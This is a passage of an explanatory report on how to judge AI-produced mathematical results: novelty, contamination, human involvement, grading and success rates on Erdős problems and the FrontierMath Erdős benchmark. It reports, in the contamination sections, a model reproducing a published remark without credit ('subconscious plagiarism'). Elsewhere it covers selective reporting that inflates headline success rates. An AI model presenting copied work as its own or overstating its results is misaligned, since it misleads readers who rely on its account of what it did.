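A correctness check also can't show how much a result matters, because valid proofs of a modest result and of a breakthrough pass the same checks. For the second round, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked for which p a weighted average of coin tosses is at least p with probability at least p. Each coin lands heads with probability p, and counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. They had proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and described their main idea as closer to "a nice note" than a fundamental breakthrough. They suspected that extending the proof to every p up to 1/3 could be as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost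 40 years.

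## How can anyone tell that a result is new?

It can be very hard to find out whether anyone has already solved a problem. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganized sources, and the solutions often are too. In practice, "open" on the Erdős site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

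This was true before AI got involved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine notes that people had solved some of them years earlier. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Other lists have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed a question about groups after a second review found the answer in the literature.

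### Four kinds of answer

After running Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues had 13 correct answers to the questions Erdős meant to ask. They sorted these into four categories:

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found what seems to be the first correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Found what seems to be the first correct answer to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
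| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a correct solution that people later found in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The team claims novelty only for the four answers in the first two rows. A rediscovery is still better evidence of mathematical ability than a literature identification, because the system apparently constructed the argument itself.

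The team spent longer investigating the literature and the intended meaning of the problems than checking the proofs. At one point nine solutions seemed new. That number fell to four because the mathematicians and outside experts found earlier work, not because of mistakes in the proofs.

It can be unclear which category a result belongs in. For problem 659, which is about arranging points so that few different distances occur, Feng and colleagues found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer. The post didn't deal with one of the arrangements that a full solution has to rule out, so Aletheia had arguably completed the solution. They still counted its result as a rediscovery, which was the cautious choice.

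### An exam question and a passing remark

Problem 397 is about the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m, which we can call M(m). For example, M(2) = 6 and M(3) = 20. In 1980, Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of such numbers to equal another product of them, with no m used twice. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

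M(k) × M(2k − 2) × M(8k² − 8k + 2) = M(k − 1) × M(2k) × M(8k² − 8k + 1)

For k = 3, this is M(3) × M(4) × M(50) = M(2) × M(6) × M(49). Since M(50) is 3.96 times M(49), the equation reduces to 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 6 × 924, and both sides equal 5,544.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later found the same counterexample. Somebody noticed the nearly identical question in the 2012 Chinese exam only after that. In an online discussion of the exam, one person had called the question "too easy". A search of research journals would probably have missed the question, but the discussion had been online for more than a decade, so the models may have been trained on it.

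Problem 1089 is about the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. In the plane, three points can all be the same distance apart, but four can't, so four points guarantee two distances. Erdős wanted to know whether this number, divided by dⁿ⁻¹, approaches a limit as d grows. Aletheia correctly answered that for n of 2 or more the limit is 1/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1.

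Human experts eventually found the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi Bannai and Etsuko Bannai. The solution qualified as an independent rediscovery, but only in the sense that nobody found Aletheia opening that paper in its reasoning log. Aletheia mentioned the paper's sequel many times in the log and used a theorem from the sequel in its proof. Feng and colleagues thought this was very likely a case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces something from its training data without crediting the source.

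### From copying to recombining

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, lists the degree of contamination among the facts that announcements of AI results often leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a range. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

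Aletheia's answer to problem 1089 is probably close to the copying end. The Möbius band solutions that Abouzaid and colleagues described are a little further along, because they adapt a published proof to a new question. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to Erdős problems 401, 728 and 729 seem to draw more loosely on earlier work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce them, stresses how closely they follow human arguments. Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 is further still from copying, because it uses a classical idea but doesn't seem to follow any earlier argument.

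### How to look for a precedent

The obvious test is to search the literature. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to automate this with a program that translates a paper's theorems into Lean. The program searches for each theorem in Mathlib and in two indexes that together hold about 17 million statements from preprints, journals and textbooks. It discards anything published after the paper, and a language model then classifies each remaining candidate as equivalent to the theorem, more general, more specific or different.

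Porto tested the program on papers withdrawn because someone else had already proved the results. The earlier results tended to predate online preprints, and the indexes didn't contain them, so a better search method wouldn't have found them. Automated search is therefore more useful for noticing that two groups have proved the same thing in the same month than for finding a remark in a paper from 1981.

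Reasoning logs show which pages a system opened, but not what it learned in training. Outsiders often can't see the logs. When OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, it published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original output, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

A training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains nothing new, can fill part of this gap. On November 20, 2025, Wouter van Doorn posted a construction in a comment on the page for Erdős problem 367. Less than three weeks later, Aletheia used the same construction to answer part of problem 935. The comment was too recent to be in the training data, and the log shows that Aletheia hadn't opened the page, so Feng and colleagues could rule out copying from van Doorn. They couldn't rule out that the model had learned the ideas behind it elsewhere, since they say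 experts know the argument well.

Adamczewski and Bloom also rely on training cutoffs. As of August 2026, nobody knew a proof or disproof of any of the 68 conjectures in their benchmark, so a model trained before then can't have memorized a known solution. It could still have seen a solution that everybody had overlooked, but this is less likely because they chose much-studied problems.

If somebody does find an older proof, comparing it with the AI's can help. Shared notation and phrasing suggest copying. A similar argument is weaker evidence, because an easy problem may have only one natural solution. Porto proposes measuring the distance between two Lean proofs by the earlier results they rely on:

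distance = 1 − (results that both proofs use ÷ results that at least one proof uses)

Two proofs that use exactly the same results have a distance of 0, and two with no results in common have a distance of 1. Porto formalized only the statements of the theorems in the tests on real papers, so those tests didn't use this measure.

People also find the comparison difficult. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 in six attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom thought these contained three distinct arguments. They call the question of when two proofs are really different "subtle and subjective".

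### A new proof of an old theorem

Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 281, a number theory question that Erdős helped pose in 1980. Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A reader of the problem's web page then noticed that an obscure theorem by Rogers reduces the question to a result that Harold Davenport and Erdős had published in 1936.

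The theorem was therefore already known, but the AI's proof of it was new. Tao confirmed that the argument, which uses ideas from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over time), was "rather different" from the one in the literature. On the community wiki that tracks AI work on the Erdős problems, he moved the result out of the section for solutions with no known precedent and into the section for solutions that have a precedent. Feng and colleagues list the result both among the novel autonomous results and among the redundant ones. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader needs to know whether "new" refers to the theorem or to the proof.

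### Why a novelty grade can only fall

Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". A search that finds no earlier solution may have missed one. Finding one later lowers the grade, which can rise again only if the older proof turns out to be wrong or incomplete.

The wiki gives a rough idea of how often grades fall. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), by June 30 it had about 60 entries for AI work with little human involvement and no known comparable literature. For about 25 more, somebody found comparable literature afterwards. So comparable literature has turned up for roughly three in ten of the entries that at first had none known, and it may turn up for more.

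In February, Feng and colleagues went further and found it plausible that humans had already discovered all the AI solutions that still seemed new for Erdős problems, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but had never published them because they weren't important enough. That was reasonable for the easy problems AI was solving at the time. It is much harder to believe of a famous conjecture, because anyone who had solved it would have had a strong reason to publish.

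Corrections also spread slowly. *From Solvers to Research* still credits Aletheia with five apparently new solutions, months after Feng and colleagues reduced the number to four.

### Does recombining known methods count?

A great deal of human research only rearranges what people have already worked out, so an AI's result should not be denied the label "new" for doing the same. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method.

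One example is GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962. The conjecture is that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. A tree is a connected network with no closed loops.

The proof counts the same thing in two ways, which is a standard technique. Put the network's points in any order and mark one that has a link to the first. If the network has m links, there are exactly 2m × (n − 1)! ways to do this. The AI showed that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, there are at most (k − 2) × n! ways. This means that:

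2m × (n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2) × n!

Dividing both sides by 2 × (n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links than this must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Counting in two ways is a very old technique, but nobody had made it work on this problem in 64 years.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* defines a theorem as new if it isn't easy to prove from current knowledge. By this standard, the Erdős–Sós proof established something new even though its technique was familiar. The answer to problem 652 was not new, even if nobody had written it down, because it follows immediately from published results. The definition was meant for judging an AI against its own starting knowledge, so a system could count as discovering a published theorem it had never seen. When grading research, the result has to be compared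 with everything that people have published.

The sceptics' argument about attribution is stronger. Mathematicians who combine other people's ideas are expected to credit their sources, and Tao observes that AI-written mathematics often doesn't explain how a result relates to earlier work. Without that explanation, readers have to work out for themselves which parts are new.

### How original are the stronger results?

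Unlike the many obscure Erdős problems that AI has solved, problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183 were famous and had been studied in numerous papers, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Mathematicians are unlikely to have overlooked an earlier solution to problems like these, so the remaining question is how original the methods were.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that Liam Price had got a solution to another Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Some prominent mathematicians had tried and failed to solve the problem, and the AI seemed to have used a totally new method for problems of this kind.

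Mathematicians have already reused the number-theoretic approach behind the unit distance disproof. Will Sawin of Princeton University used it to find a better arrangement of points. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sawin, Bloom and their colleagues also used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, which says roughly that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. They presumably settled only one version, because Adamczewski and Bloom still listed the version for whole numbers as open in August. Bloom had already thought about the problem a good deal, and said that people try harder once they know something might be possible. The AI's result may therefore have helped partly by encouraging mathematicians, but other people's use of a method is still better evidence of originality than a first impression.

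Mathematicians have had less time to judge GPT-6 Astra's proofs. It found five solutions in Bloom and Adamczewski's tests, and Bloom considers the one to problem 571 the most difficult. That problem is about how many links a network can have without containing a given smaller network. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases, and Bloom expects it to take some time to work out how the AI's proof relates to theirs.

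## Who decides how important a result is, and how much the machine did?

A computer can check a proof, and a literature search may find an earlier one, but mathematicians still have to judge how much a result matters and how much of it to credit to the AI. Careful experts can disagree about both.

### Grading before and after the solution

Paul Erdős graded his own problems in advance by offering money for solutions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he offered $10 or $25 for some and thousands for those he considered important or difficult. Thomas Bloom also judged importance in advance when he chose 68 conjectures in August 2026 for the benchmark that he and Tom Adamczewski built. He took them from the 652 problems then open on his website, choosing conjectures whose proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal if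 a person had found it and would interest many people in the field.

Bloom calls this "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum), a favorite topic of his, and he left out some problems for which Erdős had offered large prizes. Another expert would have made a different list. But Bloom made his list before any of the problems had been solved, so he couldn't raise or lower a grade because an AI had succeeded.

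A grade given in advance applies to the question, and the answer may be worth more or less. Problem 1 on Bloom's site, for example, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Doubling each time, as in the first set, gives a fraction of 1/2, and the mathematician Tom Bohman had reduced it to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as you like, so the conjecture is false.

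Erdős called this "perhaps my first serious problem", and it dates from 1931, when he was 18. Anyone grading it in advance would have rated it highly, but they couldn't have taken into account what mathematicians later learned from the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the AI's proof doesn't say how large n has to be before the fraction gets small, though a little more work could probably fix this. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom also found what he considers a more natural way to see it, using lattices (regular grids of points).

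It therefore makes sense to keep separate grades for the question and the answer, and never to change the question's grade because of who answered it. Epoch removed the hypergraph problem after GPT-5.4 Pro had solved it. Epoch may have been right that the problem was never notable enough, but readers can't easily tell whether it was correcting an earlier mistake or thought less of the problem because an AI had solved it.

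### Old problems and "easy" ones

How long a problem has been open reflects neglect as well as difficulty. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. The solutions to these problems were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Problem 397 had been open for 32 years when a nearly identical question appeared on a Chinese exam.

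Problem 1 is even older, but people had worked on it. Erdős and Leo Moser proved a limit on how small the largest number can be, and others improved the examples. A record of partial results and failed attempts is much better evidence of a problem's difficulty than its age.

People may also decide that a problem must have been easy because a machine solved it. Sometimes they are right, but a proof can be easy to follow and still have been hard to find. Problem 74 asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that it did, and Astra proved that it doesn't. The argument is elementary. Astra found a disproof in all six of its attempts, so the problem was evidently easy for Astra, but the people who posed it had guessed the wrong answer, and four other recent AI models failed to solve it.

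AI's success can also change how much people value solving a problem. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying, because "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." That is a reasonable way for a mathematician to choose what to work on, but it doesn't make the answers less important.

### Journals and automatic rankings

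Journal acceptance is the closest thing mathematics has to an official grade for a finished result. OpenAI published comments on the unit distance disproof from nine mathematicians, including Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* and the journal had wanted a quick opinion, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation."

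Journals are better at recognizing theorems than the ideas that make theorems possible. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his own career. The theorem he considers his second best took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted this work to a journal, but he used one of the definitions to prove a well-known conjecture, and the *Annals* published the proof. That proof made his reputation, although he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. A scale based on journal publication would grade the proof highly and miss the definitions.

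In his congress essay, Tao describes a stage after publication in which other mathematicians digest a result, connect it to related work and eventually replace its first proof with the right one for textbooks. He thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can do least to speed up.

AI could in principle rank results much faster. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics together, attaches a status to each result. One result on the Collatz conjecture is labeled "Lean formalization checked · acceptance review open", with a note on what earlier researchers had proved. These details are useful, but they describe the evidence for the result, not its importance. A program could also rank theorems by how much later work cites them, much as search engines rank web pages by their links, but a new theorem has no citations yet.

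Feng and colleagues insist that only mathematicians expert in the particular problem can judge its significance. Tao would let journals use AI to flag missing citations or incoherent writing, but would keep human referees. That division seems right for now, since a missing citation is much easier to define than an important idea.

### Is solving problems the right thing to grade?

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. The medallists say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying. An AI can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. They write that solving problems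 is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding, and that churning out true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

Counting solved problems is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tao's essay lists several goals of mathematics, including new theories, training students and a shared body of knowledge. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of overall progress. It stops being one if a company can pursue solutions without advancing the other goals.

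Solving a problem can be very different from understanding it. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

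Even within a single proof, the hardest part may be working out what to prove. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". (A lemma is an intermediate result.) Similarly, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof* that Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was possible only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way to study how they change.

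There is still a good case for grading solutions. Abouzaid and colleagues chose to test proofs because finding them is the best-defined and most measurable stage of research, and say the other stages need tests too. An answer to an open problem also shows directly whether AI can extend what people know, which an exam can't. And a solution can give mathematicians new ideas, as the unit distance disproof did within days. Klainerman is sceptical of predictions that AI will replace mathematicians, but says "so much the better" if it can prove statements that have resisted their best efforts.

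The medallists' objection applies most strongly to counting solved problems. If anything, it supports grading them, because a grade can at least distinguish a forgotten exercise from a result that changes a field. But a high grade does not measure how much understanding a solution brings. A proof that nobody can explain and one that starts a new theory could both reach Level 3 on the DeepMind scale, and it may take decades to see the difference.

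### Where people come in

Autonomy is hard to judge because the evidence is often in private conversations with a model, and because people can affect a result at many points. Lauren Williams asked in Scientific American how anyone can separate the human contribution from the AI's once people take part. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, may have to answer this question. According to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, and the institute has not decided who would get the money.

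*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) quotes a useful definition of an autonomous solution from First Proof's organizers. The AI has to produce a proof that meets the usual standards of rigor and scholarship. It should not rely on people "for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of the problem. Each kind of human involvement can therefore be tested by asking whether the person supplied any mathematics or any hint about where to find it.

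**Choosing the problem** passes this test, because a question doesn't contain its answer. If a person chose the problem, that should not lower the grade for a proof, but the AI gets no credit for finding the question.

Whether **prompting** should lower a grade depends on what the prompt contains. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they misleadingly presented the problem as easier. Price also had a fresh chat check each solution, and repeated this until one looked sound. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions himself, so he is unlikely to have supplied the key ideas. Programs now automate the same loop. Prompts like these shouldn't lower a grade, but a prompt that names the right technique should.

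**Retrying** is more contentious. In the first round of First Proof, OpenAI sometimes suggested that its model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this "strictly against the rules", though Abouzaid and colleagues later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. The strategies apparently came from the model, so OpenAI's staff may have added no ideas of their own. But they told it which of its ideas were promising, and judging that is a large part of an expert's skill. Simply asking for another attempt is harmless, but pointing the model to the right approach seems enough to deny the result an A.

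**Selecting outputs** can make a system look much better without changing any of its proofs. Google ran two versions of Aletheia on the First Proof questions. One version solved four and the other five, by the majority verdict of the experts Google consulted. Taking the better answer to each question gave six. Feng, Jung and colleagues describe this as autonomy "in the strictest sense" because nobody intervened while Aletheia was working, but they say they used their own expertise to choose the preferred answers. The letter for each proof should stay the same, since the AI wrote all of it. But the total of six reflects the work of two versions of Aletheia and of the mathematicians who chose between their answers.

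Repairing a proof can mean correcting a slip or supplying a missing idea. Feng, Jung and colleagues were unsure how to classify a case in between, where a reviewer asks for clarification and the AI then makes its argument more rigorous. They thought this could still count as autonomous if the full transcript was public and observers agreed that the reviewer had contributed no mathematics. But knowing which step to question takes expertise. They avoided this problem by not asking the AI system Aletheia any questions, even about points they didn't understand.

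**Writing up** a finished argument shouldn't lower the grade. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that AI generated the arguments, while its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. It adds that claiming human authorship of such proofs would be misleading. Sometimes, though, the writer also improves the mathematics. Wouter van Doorn says that AI should get most of the credit for many of his recent papers, but also that his final proofs are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's. The original proof may then deserve an A and the published one a C.

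Even an AI that works alone uses ideas that people developed earlier. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) says that AI assembled the strategy for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof from a human research program. As far as anyone knew in September, nobody had read all 166 pages, which makes it hard to say how much the AI added. The same essay describes a much stricter test, in which an AI without access to outside data or theory would have to decide whether a deep conjecture is true. No human mathematician works like that, so failing the test would be little help in deciding who deserves credit for a particular proof. Building on published work shouldn't lower the grade for autonomy, but it may well lower the grade for novelty.

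### What an interaction card shows

Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card" to record who did what. It lists each exchange in order and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for Lee and Seo's paper on independent sets, which received a C, has this structure:

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Human | Asked for a proof of an inequality about independent sets |
| Gemini Deep Think | Gave a fully correct solution |
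| Human | Asked about a harder extension |
| Aletheia | Outlined a proof, with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas |
| Human | Worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs |

A reader can see from this why the grade is a C, and the card is short enough to print beside a headline.

The card leaves out the failures, though. Lee and Seo also gave the harder question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Feng and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but it isn't on the card. They also admit that some collaborations are too messy for this format. A card for several weeks of conversation would have to summarize it, and whoever wrote the summary would decide which human contributions were important enough to include.

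### Did Tao's trade-off last?

In January 2026, Tao observed that among the Erdős problems people had solved with AI, the more of the work the AI did, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. The solutions ranged from short proofs by standard techniques, which AI found alone, to difficult research papers, which people wrote mostly by traditional means, using AI for jobs such as code, references and pictures. Between these were AI improvements to existing solutions, then moderately complicated new solutions that people and AI worked out together.

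A typical result from that month was the solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. The solution was a milestone for AI, but nobody considered it a major advance in mathematics.

The pattern lasted about four months before new results showed that high autonomy and high difficulty can go together. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and the original paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. If the company's account is right, this was a largely autonomous result at the level of a top journal. Adamczewski and Bloom then tested Astra under conditions they controlled, with no internet access and no human guidance. It solved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures within the standard budget, and three more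 when they allowed more attempts and spending.

Tao was describing the results available at the time, so the later ones don't prove him wrong. A weaker version of the trade-off may still hold for the hardest problems. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and the Navier–Stokes proof drew on a human program. Neither case shows whether an AI given only the question would have succeeded.

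### Crediting people for what AI can't do

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes judging a paper as human research by what is left after subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What is left might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organization of a theory. People would also get credit for taking responsibility for the work.

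One advantage of Guo's method is that nobody has to find out who secretly used AI. Guo thinks writing style isn't a reliable way to tell, so he would apply the same standard to every paper. His method would also reward work like Bessis's definitions, which journals tend to undervalue. An AI might reproduce the short proof once it had the definitions, but somebody had to think of them.

Guo's rule discounts a person's contribution if AI could have supplied it. This is almost the reverse of DeepMind's H, which discounts an AI's contribution if people could have supplied it. In the paper on arithmetic volumes, the mathematicians and an AI each proved the same formula for one family of eigenweights. Proving it counts as something people could do on DeepMind's scale and as something AI could do under Guo's rule. The mathematicians keep credit for the surrounding theory under both.

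The practical difficulty is deciding what AI can reproduce. A model may fail once and succeed on the tenth attempt, or prove a lemma easily once somebody has found the right statement. If the paper is already online, the model may copy it. The standard also rises with every new model, so a proof that earned full credit in January could earn none by December. To be fair to authors, a committee using Guo's method would have to fix the date, the tools and the budget, and test the AI without showing it the paper.

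## How often does AI solve open problems when failures are counted?

When researchers have counted the failures, AI has usually solved about 0.5 to 10 percent of the open problems it attempted. The figure depends on which problems the researchers chose and what they accepted as a solution, and a single run can produce several quite different percentages.

### What announcements leave out

Adamczewski and Bloom list five weaknesses in the evidence from announced successes. Four come from Terence Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians.

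The most important problem is reporting bias. People announce successes and say nothing about failures, so the public doesn't learn the base rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of problems attempted. Suppose that hobbyists and researchers make 1,000 attempts and 1 percent succeed. The public hears about ten solved problems, all of them genuine, but not about the other 990 attempts.

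Announcements also tend to omit the resources used, including how many attempts the AI made. They may not explain how much a mathematician guided it or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add to Tao's list that nobody tries different models on the same problems. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the newest model was necessary or last year's would have been enough.

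Researchers can fix most of this by choosing the problems beforehand, giving every model the same budget and allowing no human involvement. Contamination is harder to deal with, though using unsolved problems helps.

### One run, four success rates

Google DeepMind's test of Aletheia is still one of the best-documented counts. From December 2 to 9, 2025, the team ran it on the 700 Erdős problems that were then marked open. Feng and colleagues published the number of answers that survived each stage:

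| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that seem to be new, in whole or in part | 4 |

The last figure is the corrected one from Feng and colleagues' March revision of their other paper.

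These numbers give at least four success rates:

- 63 ÷ 200 = 31.5 percent
- 13 ÷ 200 = 6.5 percent
- 13 ÷ 700 = 1.9 percent
- 4 ÷ 700 = 0.6 percent

Of the answers that passed Aletheia's checker, 31.5 percent were mathematically valid, but only 6.5 percent were valid and answered the right question. A mathematician deciding whether to read such an answer would care more about the second figure. Aletheia produced a correct and relevant answer for 1.9 percent of the whole list, including answers that came from old papers. The most relevant figure for how often AI solves open problems is 0.6 percent, or 0.3 percent if partial solutions don't count.

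A company could truthfully put 31.5 percent in a headline, but the figure is a share of answers that had already passed a filter, and most readers would assume it was a share of problems.

Some of the 50 valid but irrelevant answers were due mainly to the problem statements Aletheia was given. The team hadn't included the website's definitions, so Aletheia often used a different, equally legitimate meaning of a technical term. On problem 75 it solved a nontrivial question, but outside experts then found that the question was wrong. The website had copied it accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated his own problem.

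The 0.6 percent could also be a little low. The team concentrated on the 212 answers that passed the automatic check, and the rest could have included a correct solution. Most graders in the first human round weren't specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly, accepting some mistakes to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for the experts.

People had to sort through 212 answers to find four new ones, or 53 for each. Feng and colleagues, who emphasized their counts on Tao's advice, point out that the usual evidence for AI "accelerating science" consists of tasks on which it beat a human. That evidence leaves out the hours people spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching the literature for a source the AI may have copied.

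### Two more counts of Erdős problems

In early 2026, The Decoder reported on a new database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. It showed success rates of 1 to 2 percent, with the successes clustered among the easier problems. Aletheia's rate of 1.9 percent is similar, but it includes solutions that Aletheia found in published papers, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

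The clustering matters because it affects whether trying again would help. A 2 percent success rate could mean that AI has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem, in which case more attempts would help a lot. It could equally mean that AI reliably solves one problem in fifty and has no chance on the others, so more attempts would not help.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a system search for formal proofs of all 353 Erdős statements then in a public Lean collection. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it settled nine, or 2.5 percent. The collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others, so settling a statement doesn't always solve a problem. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and the system unambiguously solved four of those problems. It settled two of the three parts of a fifth and a variant of a sixth, so both remain open. The answer to the seventh,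 problem 741, depends on what "density" means.

None of these lists was chosen for importance. Aletheia attempted everything marked open, and Tsoukalas and colleagues took whatever volunteers had formalized.

### Sixty-eight harder problems

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark built on 68 conjectures Bloom selected, was designed to be much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber by August 2026.

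Each model gets one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. It can run programs and consult a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but has no internet access. To succeed, it has to write a proof or disproof in Lean that passes Comparator, the strict checking program.

The first results came out on September 1. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

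Astra also disproved problem 1, which would have been its third result, but only after spending $405, which was over the $300 limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom rightly didn't count it. OpenAI hadn't announced Astra's prices when the test took place, so the testers used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 therefore ran to between $545 and $572. Excluding the result doesn't fully correct for the error, because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, and it might have worked differently if it had known.

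Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with more money and a different setup. It eventually solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total. "Five of 68" and "two of 68" are both accurate, but the five took repeated attempts and about ten times the budget. The other models didn't get the extra attempts, so their zeros can be compared only with Astra's two.

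The Lean requirement probably lowers all these scores, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalizing it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized. A model that found that disproof during this test would almost certainly have scored zero for it.

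By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. The count was zero in August, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of the 17. Because the count includes every known solution, by AI or people, with no limit on money or attempts, the solved quarter of the list isn't any model's success rate.

### How uncertain is 2 out of 68?

Two successes are too few to estimate Astra's success rate precisely. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for 2 out of 68 is about 0.4 percent to 10 percent. If Astra's true rate on problems like these were 0.4 percent, it would still have had about a 1 in 40 chance of solving two or more, and if the rate were 10 percent, it would have had a similar chance of solving two or fewer.

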